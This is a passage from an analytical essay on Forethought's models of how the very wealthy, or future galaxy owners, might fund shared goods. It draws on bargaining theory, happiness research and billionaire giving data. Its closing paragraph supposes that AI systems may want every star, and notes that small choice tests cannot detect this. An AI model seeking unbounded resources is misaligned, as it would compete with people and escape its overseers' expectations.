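The scheme works only if people's values partly overlap. If everyone came to want exactly the same thing, they would fund it without a deal, and if their values didn't overlap at all, they would have nothing to fund together. Any group with some values in common can pool its resources, even if the rest of the world stays out.

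### If people's wants level off

Forethought's results hold most clearly when people value everything linearly. Forethought also tested several other kinds of preference, and in each, coordination raised spending on the consensus good or left it unchanged, but spreading power sometimes lowered it.

Suppose a hundred people have equal shares of the world's wealth. Each person's value is the square root of her own private spending plus a tenth of the square root of everyone's combined spending on the consensus good. Under Forethought's equations for this type of case, a single person who owned everything would spend about 1 per cent of it on the consensus good. The hundred owners acting separately would spend about 0.01 per cent of the total wealth, because each still has pressing private wants and leaves the consensus good to the others. If they acted together, they would spend half.

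The ranking can change if people want only a fixed amount for themselves. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for herself and, after that, cares only slightly about the consensus good. A ruler who owned 150 units would keep one and spend 149 on the good. Now suppose a hundred people shared the 150 units. If they cared so little about the good that they would not give up one unit of their own to add a hundred units to it, they would keep 100 and spend only 50 on it. If they cared a little more, they would spend all 150 on it.

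The dictator's advantage in this case is having only one person to satisfy, and it almost disappears when resources are plentiful. If ten billion people each wanted a whole star, nearly all the reachable stars would still be available for the consensus good, even without a government to collect them, because nobody would have a competing use. The satiable owner of 90 per cent of the universe would only have to care about the consensus good a little to use the surplus for it, since that surplus might otherwise go unused.

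A bigger challenge to Forethought's argument is that people may give a fixed share of their income to others, however much good it does. People today rarely give much more to charity when they learn that it does far more good per dollar than they thought. If they do give a fixed share, a discount of 99.99999999 per cent would not change how much they give.

Forethought derives this pattern from the Nash bargaining solution, applied to two sides of one person. Let the selfish side's value be *xᵃ*, where *x* is what the person spends on herself, and the altruistic side's value be *gᵇ*, where *g* is what she gives. Their product, *xᵃgᵇ*, is largest when she divides her money between *x* and *g* in the ratio *a* to *b*, however rich she is. If coordination makes each dollar she gives count N times over, the altruistic side's value becomes (N*g*)*ᵇ*. This multiplies the product by a constant,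 so the best division doesn't change.

If everyone gave 10 per cent in this way, a tenth of the galaxies would go to the consensus good, whether a dictator or ten billion equal owners held them. Someone who cared only about that good would value this future at 0.1, and voluntary taxes or contracts would not raise that value. A tax that took more than people wanted to give could raise it, but the taxpayers would have no reason to vote for it.

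The constant fraction depends on both sides' wants levelling off in the same way, and they may not. If the selfish side's wants are logarithmic and the altruistic side's are linear, their bargain is the same as the one between the logarithmic S and the linear L. If resources are counted in stars, the selfish side would take about 2 per cent of the universe and leave the rest to the altruistic side, whose share would keep rising as the person got richer.

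Forethought notes a limit of this derivation. In the bargain, *g* is what the person herself gives, since her altruistic side gains nothing from the agreement if other people do the giving. She therefore cares about how much she gives, not about the total, so the good she pays for isn't really a public one. She resembles the donors who want to be seen as good, and many people today may be like her. It is unclear whether they would behave the same way with a galaxy to spend, and Forethought says it is unsure how far its conclusions extend.

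### Partners who can never meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds would remove the temptation to free-ride, and would work even under a dictator. It starts from the idea that the universe, or a multiverse, may hold vast numbers of agents who make decisions much as you do. You can't affect them, but your choice is evidence about theirs. If you spend a dollar on copies of yourself, they are probably spending on copies of themselves, which you don't value, whereas if you spend it on a consensus good, they are probably doing the same, and you value all of it.

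The multiplier is the number of agents whose choices correlate with yours and who share your consensus values, divided by the number who share your idiosyncratic ones. Forethought suggests that it could exceed 10³⁰, and that even a 1 per cent correlation between your choice and theirs could matter a lot. Its authors disagree about how large the multiplier is, because agents who decide as you do may also tend to share your idiosyncratic values.

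The argument depends on evidential decision theory, under which you should act as you would want everyone who decides similarly to act. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your own choice count, so your dollar buys one dollar's worth of the consensus good, whatever distant strangers do, and the dictator goes back to making copies. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right. Those who accept the evidential one must also guess how similar they are to agents they can never observe.

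## Evidence on whether wants level off with wealth

Whether people pool their resources or trade away their galaxies depends on what they still want once they are rich. In the example of a thousand people with equal stakes, a hundred had linear values, and trade multiplied the lone altruist's share by ten. If 250 had had linear values, trade would have multiplied it by only four, because more people would have split what the satiable ones gave up. The multiplier is one divided by the fraction of people with linear values.

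Nobody owns a galaxy yet, so the evidence about that fraction comes from money.

### How fast a dollar loses its value

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six large surveys of happiness or life satisfaction, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, to estimate how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as income rises. They expressed this as a single number, ρ (rho). If one person earns ten times as much as another, an extra dollar adds 10^ρ times less to the richer person's happiness. Value is linear when ρ is 0, so a dollar is worth the same to both people, and logarithmic when ρ is 1, so a dollar is worth a tenth as much to the richer person.

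After controlling for age, sex, education, marital status and employment, they estimated the ρ that best fitted each survey. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. The best overall estimate was 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37), which implies that a dollar is worth about an eighteenth as much to someone with ten times the income.

If ρ is 1, value is logarithmic in income and rises without limit, but if ρ is above 1, it approaches a ceiling. At 1.26, multiplying a person's income by ten gives them 45 per cent of all the extra happiness that more money could bring. Multiplying it by a thousand gives 83 per cent, and by 50 million, 99 per cent. The Sun gives off more than 10²³ times the power that an average person uses today. If someone's income grew by that factor, they would be within 0.02 per cent of the ceiling even at a ρ of 1.16, so one star would be enough to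 satisfy them.

That calculation applies the estimate far outside the range of the data. The incomes in the paper's graphs span a factor of about fifty, and the analysis excludes the 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes for their circumstances and the 5 per cent with the lowest. Four of the six surveys, taken individually, are also compatible with a ρ of exactly 1, which would mean there is no ceiling.

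The figure is also an average. Estimates for subgroups divided by sex, age, education and marital status ranged from 1.13 to 1.44, but the method can't show how individuals within a group differ. Any of these groups could include a minority whose wants never level off.

People might also bunch their answers near the top of a scale that stops at 10, which would make money seem to lose its value faster than it does. Layard and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including testing whether answers varied less among happier people. The answers did vary less, but correcting for this lowered ρ only to 1.24.

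A harder problem is that the bargaining models depend on which gambles a person would take, not on how happy the outcomes would make them. Estimates of ρ from choices under uncertainty range from 0 to 10 or more. Contestants on a game show behaved almost as if each extra dollar were worth the same to them, while people's insurance purchases implied a ρ above 10. Layard and colleagues preferred happiness data partly because people forecast their own feelings badly, but someone bargaining over galaxies will still act on those forecasts.

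### A plateau that moves

Researchers have also disagreed about whether happiness stops rising altogether at some income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee.

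In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income. They used data from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt from "very bad" to "very good". Happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, perhaps because money does little for heartbreak, bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

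The result depends on where the analyst puts the break in the fitted line. Killingsworth and his co-authors put it at $100,000, the figure from the 2010 study adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the break from the data and found it at about $200,000, with no further rise in happiness beyond it for happy or unhappy people. But both analyses allowed happiness to jump at the break. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, ruled out such jumps, since a slightly higher salary shouldn't make anyone abruptly happier, and the best-fitting break moved to $500,000. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, fitted smooth curves instead and found no strong evidence of flattening.

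| Analysis of the same data | Where the line may bend | Where happiness stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| Killingsworth and colleagues | At $100,000, with a jump allowed | Above $100,000, for the least happy only |
| Bennedsen | Wherever fits best, with a jump allowed | Above about $200,000 |
| Derlin and colleagues | Wherever fits best, with no jump | Perhaps above $500,000 |
| Arslan | Anywhere, as a smooth curve | No clear plateau |

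The data can't settle whether wants level off with wealth, because only about 9 per cent of participants reported household incomes of $250,000 or more, and everyone above $500,000 fell into a single bracket.

Whether wants level off with wealth matters less for a bargain over galaxies than one might expect. Even a person whose happiness rises with the logarithm of income for ever is an easy partner for a linear party. In the bargaining example, the logarithmic S got 87 per cent of its maximum and left L with 95 per cent. The steeper rise among the happiest people doesn't make them linear either, because each doubling of income would have to add twice as much happiness as the one before.

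Income also explains very little of how people feel. The gap in median happiness between households on $15,000 and those on $250,000 was about five points out of 100. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache. All these studies compare different people at different incomes, so they can't show that money caused this small difference.

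### Where the questionnaire runs out

Killingsworth later compared about 33,000 working Americans with two much richer groups, one of millionaires from several countries and one from the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. People earning about $100,000 rated theirs 4.6, according to Robb Report, so most of the difference between the low-income and wealthy groups lies above that income.

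The evidence about the very rich is thin, however. Killingsworth relied on a 2018 study of millionaires and a 1985 survey, and Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note that the 1985 survey covered 49 people, each worth more than $125 million. Happy people may also be better at getting rich.

The survey's seven-point scale could also hide gains in satisfaction at very high incomes. Satisfaction rises by roughly half a point between the low earners and those on $100,000. If it kept rising at the same rate with every tenfold increase in income, it would reach 7 somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion a year. Above that, the survey would show a plateau even if people kept getting happier. Killingsworth told CBS News that it was "hard to say" whether happiness levels off at some greater wealth.

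### Asking people how much is enough

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the person the richest in the world at the time. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8 and 39 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, live in cities and value power, success and independence.

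This evidence comes closest to a count of satiable people. If everyone who wanted as much as possible had linear values and everyone else were satiable, trade would multiply a lone altruist's share by about 12 in the country with the fewest unlimited wants, and by less than 3 in the country with the most. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess for Forethought, that about a tenth of people will have roughly linear preferences, would put the multiplier near the top of that range.

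Both suppositions are doubtful. People with logarithmic wants always prefer more money to less, so they could choose $100 billion as readily as people with linear wants. And because the question was about a person's own life, a total utilitarian could sincerely answer that $1 million would be plenty and still want every galaxy filled with happy people.

In reply, economists cited work by Richard Easterlin, as Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people marked which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they owned and which they wanted. He concluded that people at every income wanted about two more of these goods than they had. Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. In their analysis, richer people had fewer unmet wants, and many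 people had none.

Journal reviewers rightly objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want, but Bain points out that the same objection counts against Easterlin. When the surveys asked more broadly, only about half of participants said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links the rise to cuts in public services, which left people to rely more on themselves. If a change in economic policy can alter how much people want within twenty years, answers given today are a weak guide to how much people would want in a society with advanced AI.

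### What billionaires give away

The very rich can already buy nearly anything sold for private use, so their giving offers some evidence about what people do with a surplus. MacAskill and Moorhouse put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion. At an assumed return of 5 per cent after inflation, that yields $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of that return. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that within rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give a larger share of their wealth, and may give a smaller one.

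Newer wealth figures change the percentage only slightly. Forbes (2026) counts 3,428 billionaires worth a total of $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) counts more billionaires, 3,795, but puts their total wealth at only $15.1 trillion. If giving is still about $50 billion, it is between 5 and 7 per cent of the assumed income.

The assumed income matters more than the count. Fortunes have lately grown much faster than 5 per cent a year. By Forbes's estimate, the wealth of the 400 richest Americans rose by $1.2 trillion in one recent year, to $6.6 trillion, while their recorded lifetime giving rose by $32 billion. That $32 billion is almost 10 per cent of what a 5 per cent return would have been, but less than 3 per cent of the actual increase. Both changes are partly due to people joining or leaving the list.

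Even the most generous Americans have not increased their giving as fast as their wealth has grown. *America's most generous givers*, in The Business Standard, reports that the country's 25 leading philanthropists had given $275 billion over their lifetimes by the end of 2025. This was $34 billion more than a year before, but only 14 per cent of their wealth, the lowest share since 2021. Of the 12 richest Americans, only Warren Buffett has given more than 10 per cent of his wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*.

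Totals for large donations are rough. eJewishPhilanthropy reports that the top 50 American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, led by Michael Bloomberg at $4.3 billion. That list seems to leave out MacKenzie Scott, who gave $7.2 billion that year according to IBTimes UK and $19.2 billion according to Fortune (2026).

These figures seem to count against the hope that people will spend most of their money on altruistic aims once their selfish wants level off. Layard and colleagues' estimate, extrapolated far beyond the incomes it came from, implies that an extra dollar is worth about 110,000 times as much to someone living on $5,000 a year as to a billionaire who spends $50 million a year. A billionaire who cared about a stranger living on $5,000 even a hundred-thousandth as much as about himself would already do better by giving the stranger that dollar than by spending it on himself.

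Most billionaires evidently keep their money, but they don't necessarily spend it on themselves. Much of it sits in companies they control, and some billionaires may be waiting to give until later in life or in their wills. Others may care about control itself, or about being richer than the next person. Or they may give a fairly steady share whatever their wealth, as in the fixed-share model. Data on annual giving can't distinguish these explanations, which lead to very different futures. A donor who is waiting would eventually give away nearly everything, while one who gives a fixed 6 per cent would keep almost 19 billion of 20 billion galaxies.

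Billionaires are also a poor sample of humanity. People content with $10 million would mostly have stopped trying to get richer long before their first billion, so the group probably contains more than its share of people with unlimited wants. An ordinary person who suddenly owned a galaxy might be easier to satisfy.

### From the largest fortune to one star

Elon Musk's $839 billion fortune is the largest Forbes has ever recorded. A 5 per cent return on it would be $42 billion a year, which is about a million times, or six orders of magnitude, more than an income of $40,000. The owner of a star could use 23 orders of magnitude more power than an average person uses today, and the owner of the affectable universe could use 22 orders of magnitude more than that.

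Over the small range of wealth studied so far, the happiness studies and the survey of ideal lives agree fairly well that most people's wants level off quickly, though a minority say theirs don't. But the giving data show that people mostly keep their surplus wealth even when it adds little to their happiness. People who want only one planetary system might likewise keep galaxies they have no use for.

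At higher levels of wealth, money may buy things no participant could have had in mind, such as the far longer lives that Bostrom imagined for digital minds. If such things go on sale, wants that level off at $10 million could start rising again, and a curve fitted to American salaries would not show this.

The human data are no guide to AI systems, which may want different things. Developers can offer AI systems choices, as Redwood Research proposed. But choices between small sums can't distinguish an AI that would be satisfied with one planet from one that wants every star, because any smooth utility curve looks straight over a small enough range.
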